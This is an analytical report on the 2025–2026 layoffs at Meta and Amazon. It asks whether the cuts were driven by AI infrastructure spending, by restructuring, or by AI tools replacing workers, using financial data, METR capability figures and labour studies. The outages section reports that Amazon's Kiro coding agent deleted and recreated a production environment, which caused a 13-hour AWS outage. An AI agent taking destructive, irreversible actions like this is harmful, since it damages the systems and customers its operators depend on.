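Many employees had drawn that conclusion themselves. They were angry about the layoffs, the weeks of silence before Gale confirmed them, and the tracking software, which recorded mouse movements and keystrokes. People who expected to lose their jobs suspected they were also training their replacements. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition against the software, and some put up flyers about it on office walls.

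The petition is a poor measure of opposition to the layoffs. It concerned only the tracking, and just over 1% of the staff signed it, though signing under one's own name a few weeks before a layoff takes some courage. A post by software engineer Mack Ward urging colleagues to sign got more than 2,000 likes. Reuters reported that before the April memo, employees had also replied to executives' posts on Meta's internal network with pictures of elephants, a reference to the elephant in the room.

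Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, ran the AI program and was one of the few executives to respond. At a meeting the week before the layoffs, he acknowledged that many employees were anxious about their futures. "It's all bad," he told them, according to a recording that the New York Times reviewed. In the last days before May 20, some people went around the offices collecting free snacks and laptop chargers in case they lost their jobs. Hundreds in New York planned to meet for drinks to "commiserate or celebrate".

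### What changed since 2022

Meta's previous large layoffs had a simpler explanation. It had hired heavily during the pandemic because it expected the surge in online activity to last. It didn't, and the share price fell. In November 2022 Meta laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff, and around four months later it announced another 10,000 cuts. Zuckerberg said of the first round, "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that." By 2023 he was less apologetic and was calling for a "year of efficiency".

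In 2026 Zuckerberg had no business failure to apologize for. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that first-quarter revenue grew 33%, the fastest rate in five years, and that net income was $26.7 billion. Meta's official reasons had also changed. It attributed the 2022 layoffs to overhiring, and those in 2026 to making room for investments it had yet to complete and a way of working it had only begun to try. Claims about what a company will need are much harder for outsiders to check than claims about past overhiring, which they can compare with headcount and revenue.

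Overhiring may have played some part in 2026 too, though Gale did not mention it in April. If 11,000 people were 13% of the staff in 2022, Meta had about 85,000 employees, and cutting 21,000 would have left about 64,000. By the end of 2025 it had nearly 79,000. Meta had therefore added roughly 15,000 people since the first wave, almost twice as many as it laid off in May. This growth lends some support to the reorganization explanation, but the calculation is rough because it ignores hiring and resignations during the first wave, and growth is not necessarily overhiring when revenue is rising this quickly.

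Meta has cut more than 30,000 people since 2022, according to Fortune. The three largest rounds total 29,000, and the smaller ones since October 2025 bring that to nearly 32,000, which is consistent with Fortune's count.

### After May

On the night of May 19, a few hours before the first layoff emails, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. The next day he told staff in his memo that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" and admitted that Meta had not communicated clearly. Employees replied by quoting the words "company-wide" and "expect" back to him, and one wrote, "Things sometimes go 'unexpectedly,'" according to Paul (2026), in *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*.

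It is unknown why he changed his mind. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, attributes the reversal to agents that did not deliver, but notes that Reuters could not establish the reason. Any one of three things might have been enough to change his mind: internal data had begun to suggest that the agents were falling short, employees were in revolt, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending on AI.

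Meta confirmed in August that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas, such as producing training data. It acknowledged the 60% scenarios but declined to name the units involved. The company said it had excluded several major units, that moving people to other work had always been an option and that it had never intended to carry out every scenario. That is a fair point about scenario planning in general, but it doesn't explain why Meta dropped a whole wave of the restructuring overnight.

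In June Zuckerberg conceded that he had made mistakes in the restructuring and repeated that he planned no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Mistakes During Meta's AI Restructuring*). He also acknowledged that managers were worried about how much their responsibilities had grown, and promised more money for team-building (Gupta, 2026, *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*). Executives paused the tracking program and let some transferred engineers return to their old teams. The number of people on the new AI projects may therefore have fallen below 7,000, though Meta has not said by how much.

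Meta kept hiring. Presenting the company's results in July, finance chief Susan Li said much of the growth in costs came from paying technical hires, especially in AI, according to SiliconANGLE. Spending on research and development was 67% higher than a year earlier. This suggests that the May round was meant more to change the mix of employees than to reduce their overall number.

Zuckerberg has not ruled out another round of layoffs. At a staff meeting in July, he said agents had not "accelerated" as fast as he had expected, but predicted they would improve within three to six months. Those six months end in January 2027, just after his assurance about layoffs expires. Reuters could not determine what Meta plans to do next.

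The most recent known cut is at Meta's French subsidiary, which in early November was completing a plan for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave, according to La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026). *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France* (Ficca, 2026) reports that the departures are voluntary and that 100 is the maximum. Losing a third of the staff is severe for one office, but it is not a company-wide layoff, so it does not contradict Zuckerberg's assurance. The departures may also be a late part of the 8,000 rather than a new round, since Gale had warned in April that timelines outside the United States would vary by country.

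## How spending on AI presses on payroll

Meta's executives have openly endorsed the budget explanation, that the company cut jobs to free money for AI infrastructure. The evidence usually cited is a line in Janelle Gale's April 23 memo about offsetting "the other investments we're making". *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending* (Wagner and Ford, 2026) quoted the line from a copy that Bloomberg had reviewed, and OPB reported that a Meta spokesperson confirmed to NPR that Bloomberg's report was accurate.

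Six days later, finance chief Susan Li told investors much the same. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), she described a leaner company that could move faster "while also helping to offset the substantial investments we're making". Although she mentioned speed first, her statement is the stronger evidence because companies can face lawsuits over what their finance chiefs tell investors.

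Mark Zuckerberg was blunter at a staff meeting on April 30. He said Meta had two main costs, "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things", and that investing more in one left less for the other. The best source is Paul's report for Reuters, which heard the session. Commentaries such as The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* rely on that report. Zuckerberg also told the meeting that the layoffs had nothing to do with Meta's reorganization around AI. That is hard to reconcile with Project OT, a single plan that included both.

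Amazon's executives have made no comparable admission.

### Why data centers and salaries compete

A company spends heavily on a data center before earning anything from it. This spending reduces free cash flow at once but reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. Meta (2026) reported about $51 billion in capital expenditure for the first half of 2026 and $12.4 billion in depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for assets such as patents). Most of the cost of what Meta bought in those six months will reduce its profits in 2027 and later.

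The delayed cost can be very large. Suppose Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 and the average asset lasts ten years, which is probably too long an estimate because so much of the budget goes to servers. The 2026 spending would add $14 billion to Meta's costs in every full year of the following decade, and spending in 2027 would add more.

Investors watch both the cash and the profit. When Meta raised its capital expenditure forecast in April, its shares fell 9% after hours, according to The Next Web. On the call that evening, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked how Zuckerberg would know that the money was earning a healthy return. Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question" and said he would watch the quality of the models, then how many people used the products, and finally the revenue. He added that Meta did not have a very precise plan for how each product would grow.

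An executive who wants to reassure investors has to find costs to cut, and infrastructure spending is hard to cut quickly. Li said on the same call that Meta's contractual commitments had grown by $107 billion in one quarter, mostly through multi-year deals for cloud computing and purchases of equipment. She said Meta could bring capacity online more slowly if it needed less than expected, but that it had repeatedly underestimated its needs.

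Payroll is much easier to reduce. The May round took about five months, from Gale's memo to the date when Meta expected most of the 8,000 people to be off its payroll.

### What the two companies are spending

Amazon spent about $128 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. It planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 and later raised that to $220 billion. According to Amazon (2026), its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 to minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Operations brought in $37.6 billion more cash than in the previous year, but spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mainly because of AI.

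Meta spends less than Amazon but has raised its plans almost every quarter. It began 2026 expecting capital expenditure of $115–135 billion, after spending $72 billion in 2025. It raised the range to $125–145 billion in April and $130–145 billion in July. In October it raised the lower end again, to $135 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

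The April increase came within a week of the layoff memo. Li attributed it mostly to higher component prices, and Zuckerberg singled out memory chips. The revision added $10 billion to both ends of the range, several times what 8,000 layoffs could save in a year.

The table shows how the spending has used up Meta's cash. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and capital expenditure includes principal payments on finance leases.

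| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 14.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

The cash that Meta's business generates has hardly changed since the end of 2025, while its capital expenditure has risen by more than half. Meta announced its layoffs just after a quarter in which it still had $12.4 billion left over, so if money was the motive, the company was acting on what it expected to spend, not on a current shortage of cash.

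Meta will probably spend more than its operations bring in again in the last quarter of 2026. It spent nearly $86 billion in the first nine months, so even the bottom of its forecast implies about $49 billion in the last quarter, which is more than its operations have brought in during any quarter shown here.

### How much of the squeeze is legal costs

Meta's accounts for 2026 also contain large legal charges unrelated to AI or payroll. In August it settled with a group of state attorneys general over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, and recorded a charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter. Operating income fell 37% from a year earlier, to $12.99 billion. Xinhua calculates that without the charge it would have been about $22.88 billion, higher than the year before.

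Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating profit, fell from 40% to 20%. The settlement charge accounts for about three quarters of that drop. Without it, the margin would have been about 35%, and the remaining five-point decline came from costs growing faster than revenue. In the second quarter, the margin fell from 43% to 31%. Without $2.40 billion in legal charges and $1.18 billion in severance, it would have been about 37%.

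The settlement has much less to do with Meta's shortage of cash than AI spending does. According to Gerut, Meta is to pay about $18 billion over the next decade, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. Even if it had already paid a tenth of that in the third quarter, removing the payment would only have brought free cash flow close to zero. AI spending caused free cash flow to fall by nearly $13 billion from a year earlier, with capital expenditure alone rising by $15.5 billion.

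The settlement cannot explain the layoffs either, because they came three months before it. But Li had warned investors in April that trials over young users might lead to a material loss, so legal risk may have made Meta a little more careful with money. That risk grew on October 21, when a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

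### What 8,000 layoffs save

Estimates of the savings depend on how much an employee is assumed to cost. JPMorgan's analysts used $300,000 to $400,000 a year, according to Invezz's *Meta rises on report of 20% layoffs* (2026). Bank of America used about $500,000, as Parameter reported. KeyBank used $300,000 to $700,000, according to Traders Union's *Meta layoffs could generate $5.5B in annual savings, Brian Sozzi notes*. The table applies these figures to the 8,000 jobs and compares the results with capital expenditure of $140 billion, the middle of Meta's latest range.

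| Yearly cost per person | Yearly saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.7% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.3% |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 2.9% |
| $700,000 | $5.6 billion | 4.0% |

On JPMorgan's assumptions, the May layoffs save Meta the equivalent of about 2% of its infrastructure spending. The 6,000 vacancies that Meta closed would have cost another $1.8–2.4 billion a year if it had ever filled them. Including them brings the total savings to 3–4% of infrastructure spending.

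JPMorgan's range could be low for Meta. The company's share-based pay, the stock it gives employees as part of their compensation, was $7.66 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $400,000 a year for each employee before any salary. That average is misleading, though, because a few AI researchers receive enormous stock awards, while the layoffs fell on recruiters, sales staff and ordinary product engineers. About $400,000 seems a fair guess for the people who left. Assuming $700,000 instead would still give only 4%.

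Severance also used up the first four to six months of savings. If the average employee left the payroll at the beginning of August, Meta would save $1.0–1.3 billion in the rest of 2026, about the same as the $1.18 billion severance cost. The layoffs therefore barely helped Meta's 2026 budget, and any real benefit begins in 2027.

Depreciation will also weigh more heavily then. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $2.0 billion higher than a year earlier, an annual rate of about $8 billion. The savings from the layoffs would cover 30–40% of that increase, so the layoffs look like a serious measure when compared with depreciation, even though they save very little relative to capital expenditure.

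### Cash or profit

Meta could have paid for its data centers in 2026 without laying anyone off, because it had much larger sources of cash than payroll cuts. It spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Stopping the buybacks for those six months freed as much money as the layoffs would save in seven to ten years. Meta also raised $24.9 billion in long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026 and ended June with $90.3 billion in cash and securities.

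Meta had options besides layoffs. Reality Labs loses about $4.6 billion a quarter, so two months of its losses roughly equal a year of savings from the layoffs. In October Meta said it would move some investment from Reality Labs into AI, according to Gerut. It also plans a new class of non-voting stock in January 2027, partly to fund investment.

These comparisons seem to rule out the simple form of the budget explanation, in which salaries pay for servers. They are still consistent with a narrower version based on operating profit. Lower payroll raises operating profit every year. Stopping buybacks preserves cash but doesn't raise operating profit, and neither does borrowing.

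Saving $2.4–3.2 billion a year would raise Meta's operating margin by about one percentage point at its third-quarter revenue. Excluding the legal charge, the margin had fallen by about five points in a year, so the layoffs could make up about a fifth of the decline. They also let Meta show investors that it is limiting the costs within its control.

Meta had a particular reason to care about this, because Li told investors in April, and the company repeated in July, that operating income for 2026 should exceed that of 2025. With depreciation climbing, Meta had to watch every other cost to keep that promise, including those that were small beside its capital expenditure. The layoffs hardly helped operating income in 2026, so the promise can't be the whole reason for them, but Meta presumably wants its profits to keep growing in 2027 as well.

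Several analysts expected the savings to go into AI. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein estimated that cutting 20% of Meta's workforce would save $5–8 billion in 2027 and add 4–7% to earnings per share (Roytburg, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg is poised to finish what Jack Dorsey started*). Meta cut 10%, which would halve the saving to $2.5–4 billion, close to the figure calculated above. Shmulik thought Meta would more likely spend the money on infrastructure than return it to shareholders. Evercore ISI took the same view of a saving of about $3 billion (AllMind AI, *Evercore ISI reiterates Meta stock rating on efficiency moves*).

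Meta's forecast is consistent with that. On April 29, after announcing the layoffs, Meta left its estimate of total expenses for 2026 unchanged at $162–169 billion. Severance costs may have offset that year's savings, or Meta may have included the layoffs in its earlier estimate.

JPMorgan's analysts estimated that even a 20% cut would save only $5–6 billion, a modest reduction in Meta's expenses, which had nearly doubled since 2022. Shmulik expected the money to go into infrastructure but left open whether AI was a convenient excuse for cuts that Meta would have made anyway. The size of the savings can't settle that question, because a dollar saved supports the margin equally whether Meta cut an unnecessary manager or needed the money for chips.

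On the April call, Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, asked Li how much of the 10% cut came from efficiencies due to AI and how much from the need to "stay fit". Li talked about productivity and infrastructure spending but did not give a breakdown.

### Fewer people, higher pay

Meta's accounts show that its spending on people rose, although Zuckerberg's remark about compute and people suggests that it fell. Share-based pay rose 58%, from $4.83 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $7.66 billion a year later, while headcount fell by 1%. The $2.8 billion increase was larger than the rise in depreciation over the same period and about four times what the layoffs save in a quarter.

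The timing of stock awards may explain some of this. But in both April and July, Li attributed rising pay costs to technical hires, especially in AI. Other employees seem to have fared worse even before the layoffs. The Miami Herald, citing Moneywise, reported that Meta cut annual raises by 5% in February 2026.

Meta was therefore spending more on both compute and staff while employing fewer people. The layoffs helped offset the cost of scarce AI specialists as well as data centers. AI was still the reason the budget was tight, but the trade-off was partly between groups of employees. The savings from cutting a recruiter's job in May, for example, may have funded part of a researcher's stock award.

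Share-based pay also weakens the link between layoffs and data centers, because a company doesn't pay it in cash. If a large part of an employee's $400,000 is stock, cutting the job improves reported profit more than cash flow. To fund construction with the stock it no longer awards, the company would have to sell new shares to someone else.

The Next Web goes further and treats the trade-off as a choice, noting that Meta earned more than $22 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and could afford its workforce. That seems right, and it is compatible with Zuckerberg's remark that more capital for one thing meant less for the other, which is true of any budget. He did not say why Meta had to take the money from payroll when it could have accepted a slightly lower margin.

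Investors might have let it do so. *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta's shares dropped 4.2% after hours in July, when the company reported the fall in free cash flow. In October, Meta reported that free cash flow had turned negative, but its shares rose more than 5% because revenue had beaten expectations. Shareholders seem willing to accept heavy spending as long as sales grow quickly, so the pressure on Meta was real but not constant. Its executives couldn't have known in April how investors would react to the October results.

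### Amazon's larger savings

The same calculation gives larger numbers for Amazon. At $300,000–400,000 a person, cutting 30,000 jobs saves $9–12 billion a year, or 4–5.5% of planned capital expenditure of $220 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because Amazon's cuts reached countries such as Costa Rica, where office staff cost less, and it may generally pay less than Meta. At $200,000 a person, the saving is $6 billion a year, or just under 3%.

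Amazon's severance may have cost less per person than Meta's. Amazon set aside $1.8 billion for it in the third quarter of 2025. If that covered both rounds of layoffs, the average was well under half of Meta's, and the savings on pay would cover it within four months under any of these pay assumptions. If it covered only the October round, the average was closer to Meta's, and the January layoffs added a further cost.

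Even so, the layoffs could not have funded the data centers. Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion over the year to September 2026, and a saving of $12 billion would have covered little more than a quarter of that. To cover all of it by cutting office staff who cost $300,000–400,000 each, Amazon would have needed to lay off 106,000–141,000 people, or 30–40% of its corporate employees.

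The layoffs' effect on profit could be substantial, as at Meta. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon reported operating income of $28.1 billion and an operating margin of 13.9%, its highest ever. A year earlier, excluding severance and another special charge, operating income was $21.7 billion and the margin was about 12%. If all 30,000 people had left and Amazon had replaced none of them, it would have saved $1.5–3 billion in the quarter, or roughly 25–50% of the increase in operating income.

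Growth in Amazon's cloud business could account for the record margin even if the layoffs had saved nothing. Amazon Web Services, which is far more profitable than the stores, increased its sales by 39% and its operating income by $6.4 billion. Amazon doesn't publish what its office staff cost, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the layoffs from that of cloud growth.

Amazon also earns back its spending on data centers more directly than Meta does, because it rents them out. Jassy expects cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta's return depends on better AI selling more ads or leading to products that people pay for. Meta also rents computing power from other companies. Amazon's third-quarter results list it among the companies that had signed new cloud agreements, so some of Meta's AI spending will become Amazon's revenue.

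Jassy's claim that Amazon's cuts were not really financial was easier to believe when he made it than it would be now. In October 2025 Amazon's free cash flow over the previous year was still positive, and its capital expenditure was far below the level it would plan for 2026, though it already intended to build more. Cost probably played some part in the cuts, as Reuters' sources had said, and savings of $6–12 billion a year are too large for Amazon to have overlooked. But there is no evidence that Amazon chose the number of layoffs to match its spending on AI, and unlike Meta's executives, Jassy has not said that his company did.

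## Whether AI tools took over the work

In June 2025, four months before Amazon's first large round of cuts, chief executive Andy Jassy told employees that he expected AI to shrink the company's office workforce "in the next few years". People who think AI replaced Amazon's workers usually cite this message, but the full text, which Amazon posted on its website, is more hedged than the line they quote. Jassy also expected Amazon to need more people for other kinds of work, and he wrote that it was hard to know how the losses and gains would balance out.

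Most of the memo is about the future. Amazon had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications built or in progress, which Jassy called a small fraction of what it would eventually build. He expected agents to do research, write code and automate routine tasks, but said many of them did not exist yet. The tools he described as already working were more modest, such as a rebuilt customer service chatbot, software that helped sellers write product pages, and better demand forecasting.

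Under the substitution explanation, a company may cut jobs because an AI tool already does the work or because it expects a tool to do the work soon. The memo therefore better supports the second version. If the company's forecast is wrong, it will still have the work but not the people who did it. Erika McEntarfer, a labor economist at Stanford, attributes layoffs to AI only in the first case. If a company has no mature agents to replace the workers, she says in TechTarget's *AI, economic pressures and other causes of Big Tech layoffs* (2026), "you're not really laying people off because of AI." That seems too strict, since a mistaken forecast about AI can still cause a layoff, but she is right that such a layoff is not evidence of what AI can do.

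If AI tools had already taken over the work, the cuts should have fallen most heavily on tasks that AI does well. The remaining staff should have produced about as much as before, and about as well, and the companies should have had little need to hire for the same work again. Cuts made in expectation of automation would fall on similar tasks, but output would stay level only if the tools were ready in time.

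### How much Amazon's engineers use AI

Amazon's engineers use AI a great deal. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), said on a podcast that around 80% of developers there used it "in some way" every day, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*. But Amazon also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, as Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* reports from the Financial Times. Garman's figure probably includes lighter uses, such as asking a chatbot a question, because the target would be pointless if 80% of developers were already coding with AI every day.

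Amazon wanted its engineers to use Kiro, its own coding assistant, which was three months old when the company announced the October 2025 cuts. That November it told staff it did not plan to support more coding tools from other companies. Some developers were frustrated that they couldn't freely use Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic that Amazon sold to customers. Amazon later relented, though a spokesperson said 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

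None of these figures measures how much work the tools do. Microsoft and Google have publicized the share of their code that AI writes, but Garman called this a "silly metric". He has a point, because a tool that writes long-winded code scores higher on it than one that does the same job in half the lines.

Amazon's retail division tracks AI adoption in more than 2,100 engineering teams, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), which summarizes an internal document that Business Insider obtained. About 60% of the teams had adopted what Amazon calls AI-native practices by February 2026, and the goal was 80%. The division measures how often each engineer releases software, how many people use the tools each month and how satisfied they are. It expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to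 raise their output tenfold, according to the human resources site People Matters.

Amazon was still working toward these targets after it had announced all 30,000 cuts. Releases per engineer is also an awkward measure of productivity during layoffs. It rises if a team ships the same software with fewer engineers, which is a real gain, but also if the team splits one release into three.

AWS, which sells AI coding tools, reported in a blog post that one team shipped more production code in five months than in the previous ten years. The post, republished as HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, also says that the number of features reaching customers has not kept pace with the surge in code. Someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works, so faster coding doesn't reduce the need for staff by the same proportion.

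Some Amazon developers doubt that coding has become much faster. Dina, a developer in New York, said that her job had become mostly fixing what AI breaks, and that many of her colleagues saw little gain in speed (Bansal, 2026, *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*). A few interviews can't establish the average effect, and people who worry about their jobs may judge the tools harshly. But usage figures could easily overstate the benefit, because Amazon was pressing people to use AI. It ran a leaderboard, KiroRank, that ranked employees by how much AI they used, but has since shut it down (Remy, *Amazon shuts down internal AI usage leaderboard*).

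### The outages

Two sets of outages raised the question of whether AI was doing the work badly. In December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let the AI tool Kiro make changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. In what GeekWire called an unusually pointed rebuttal, Amazon blamed an employee who had set the access controls wrongly. It also stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. The two accounts are largely compatible, since an employee could have given Kiro too much access, allowing it to make a destructive change.

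In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of the note traced the trend back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

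Amazon replied that AI tools were involved in only one of the incidents, in which an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company said that none involved AI-written code, and it denied a Financial Times report that it had introduced new approval rules for AI-assisted changes. A spokesperson also said that Amazon had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but the company released no data for outsiders to check, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

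Several Amazon engineers blamed the layoffs instead, telling the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes this too. If the pattern did begin in the third quarter of 2025, it started before the first large round of layoffs, so the large rounds can't be the whole cause, though they could have made it worse.

The outages are weak evidence either way, since large websites also fail when people write all the code. The briefing note is more useful. In March 2026, five months after the first cuts, it listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Amazon's retail engineers were still learning to use these tools safely, so the tools had probably not yet replaced many of their colleagues.

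### Meta's agents were still to come

The best evidence that AI agents had not taken over the work at Meta is the restructuring itself. Project OT depended on agents, yet Meta moved about 7,000 people to new projects that were mostly about building and training them. It would hardly have needed so many people to create agents that were already doing the work.

In July, Mark Zuckerberg admitted that agents had fallen short of his expectations, which also suggests that AI tools had not taken over the work of the employees Meta cut. AI may still have helped Meta's employees a good deal, but the company has not said how much of the 10% cut was due to those gains. The cuts therefore seem to reflect both a bet on future automation and pressure on Meta's budget.

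### What the models could do at each round

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides the most widely cited measure of how capable models were when the companies made their cuts. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then have AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering and AI research (METR, 2026).

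The table shows a leading model around the time of each large round of layoffs. The first figure is METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The next two, for Anthropic models, come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in early March by a METR employee. The last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set of harder tasks, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

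| Round | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Amazon, January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Meta, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| None (November 2026) | best public models | up to 27 hours |

The companies also decided on the cuts well before they announced them. Amazon had set aside severance pay by the end of September 2025, when the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person two hours. Meta's executives drew up Project OT in January 2026, when the best models could complete about half of the tasks that take a person about five hours. Those models could help office workers, but they could not have taken over thousands of office jobs.

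However, anyone extending the trend could reasonably have expected far better tools within a year, and those tools did arrive. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models now usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. An executive who cut jobs in October 2025 expecting better coding tools was right that the tools would improve, but may still have misjudged how many people the company would need.

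The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because few of the tasks were long enough to test it well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

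### Tasks and jobs

METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. One reason is reliability. GPT-5 could complete tasks of more than two hours half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 25 minutes. An employer that relies on a tool that fails one time in five still needs someone to notice the failures.

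Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. The gap probably has several causes, such as unclear instructions and unwritten knowledge.

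Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what is worth doing is a large part of many jobs at Amazon and Meta, especially managerial ones.

AI tools could still have replaced workers, because a tool can eliminate a job without doing all of it. Suppose ten engineers each spend 40% of their time writing code, and a tool halves that time. This frees 20% of each engineer's time, which adds up to the work of two engineers. If the company wants the same amount of software, and eight engineers can handle everyone's other duties, it can lay off two people. If it wants more software, it may keep all ten, or hire more because each engineer now produces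 more.

It is hard to observe AI replacing workers, because nobody could say which engineers a tool replaced. How many workers AI replaces also depends on how much people use it, which may be far less than they could. Roytburg cites Anthropic research which found that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics, while people were automating only about 33%. That was in March 2026, and the automated share has probably risen since.

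### What the employment studies found

If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, the effect should appear in employment records. The best-known evidence that it does comes from three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from the American payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could help with, and compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firms. According to a summary in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 16% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

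Comparing jobs within a firm is a good way to rule out struggling employers as the explanation, but it doesn't account for other causes that affected the exposed jobs in particular. For example, software development is highly exposed, and technology companies hired many young developers during the pandemic and then stopped. The payroll records also don't show which firms had adopted AI, as the Stanford economists acknowledge.

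Estimates of a job's exposure to AI depend on the measure used. Martha Gimbel and colleagues compared seven measures and found that computer programmers ranked in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. Both ranks are high, so the choice of measure matters little for engineers, but it could matter more for recruiters or product managers. Gimbel heads the Yale Budget Lab, a research center that tracks how quickly Americans are moving between occupations. In October 2025, the center reported that it saw no clear disruption from AI and that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet spread.

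A June 2026 study by the California Policy Lab found no statewide jump since late 2022 in unemployment insurance claims from workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to Fortune (2026). Claims did rise among college graduates in highly exposed jobs, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco area. Meta has its headquarters there, but so do many other technology companies, and the claims don't distinguish layoffs caused by AI from those caused by overhiring or a canceled product.

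In research on individual firms, however, Menaka Hampole and colleagues found that jobs near the top of the pay scale that were highly exposed to AI increased their share of employment by about 3% over five years, according to MIT Sloan. Firms that used AI grew faster, which sustained those jobs even as AI took over some of the tasks involved.

The clearest evidence that AI replaced paid work involves freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payment data from Ramp, a business-spending company, to follow firms that had relied on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. These firms adopted AI more heavily than others and reduced their spending on freelancers. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. This shows that firms replace paid labor with AI in some cases, but dropping a freelancer hired for a specific task is much easier than removing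 an employee with many duties.

### Where the 10% figure comes from

In July 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* said that the companies that invested most in AI had increased their workforce by 10%, and that this "proves exactly the opposite" of what executives claim about layoffs. The article ran with a picture of Zuckerberg, but the 10% figure, which comes from the June study by Kharazian and colleagues, has little to do with companies like Meta.

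Kharazian and Stevens work at Ramp, and Simon works at Revelio Labs, which collects employment histories from online professional profiles. The three linked payments to AI vendors with monthly headcounts at 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They split adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months and classed the top third as intensive.

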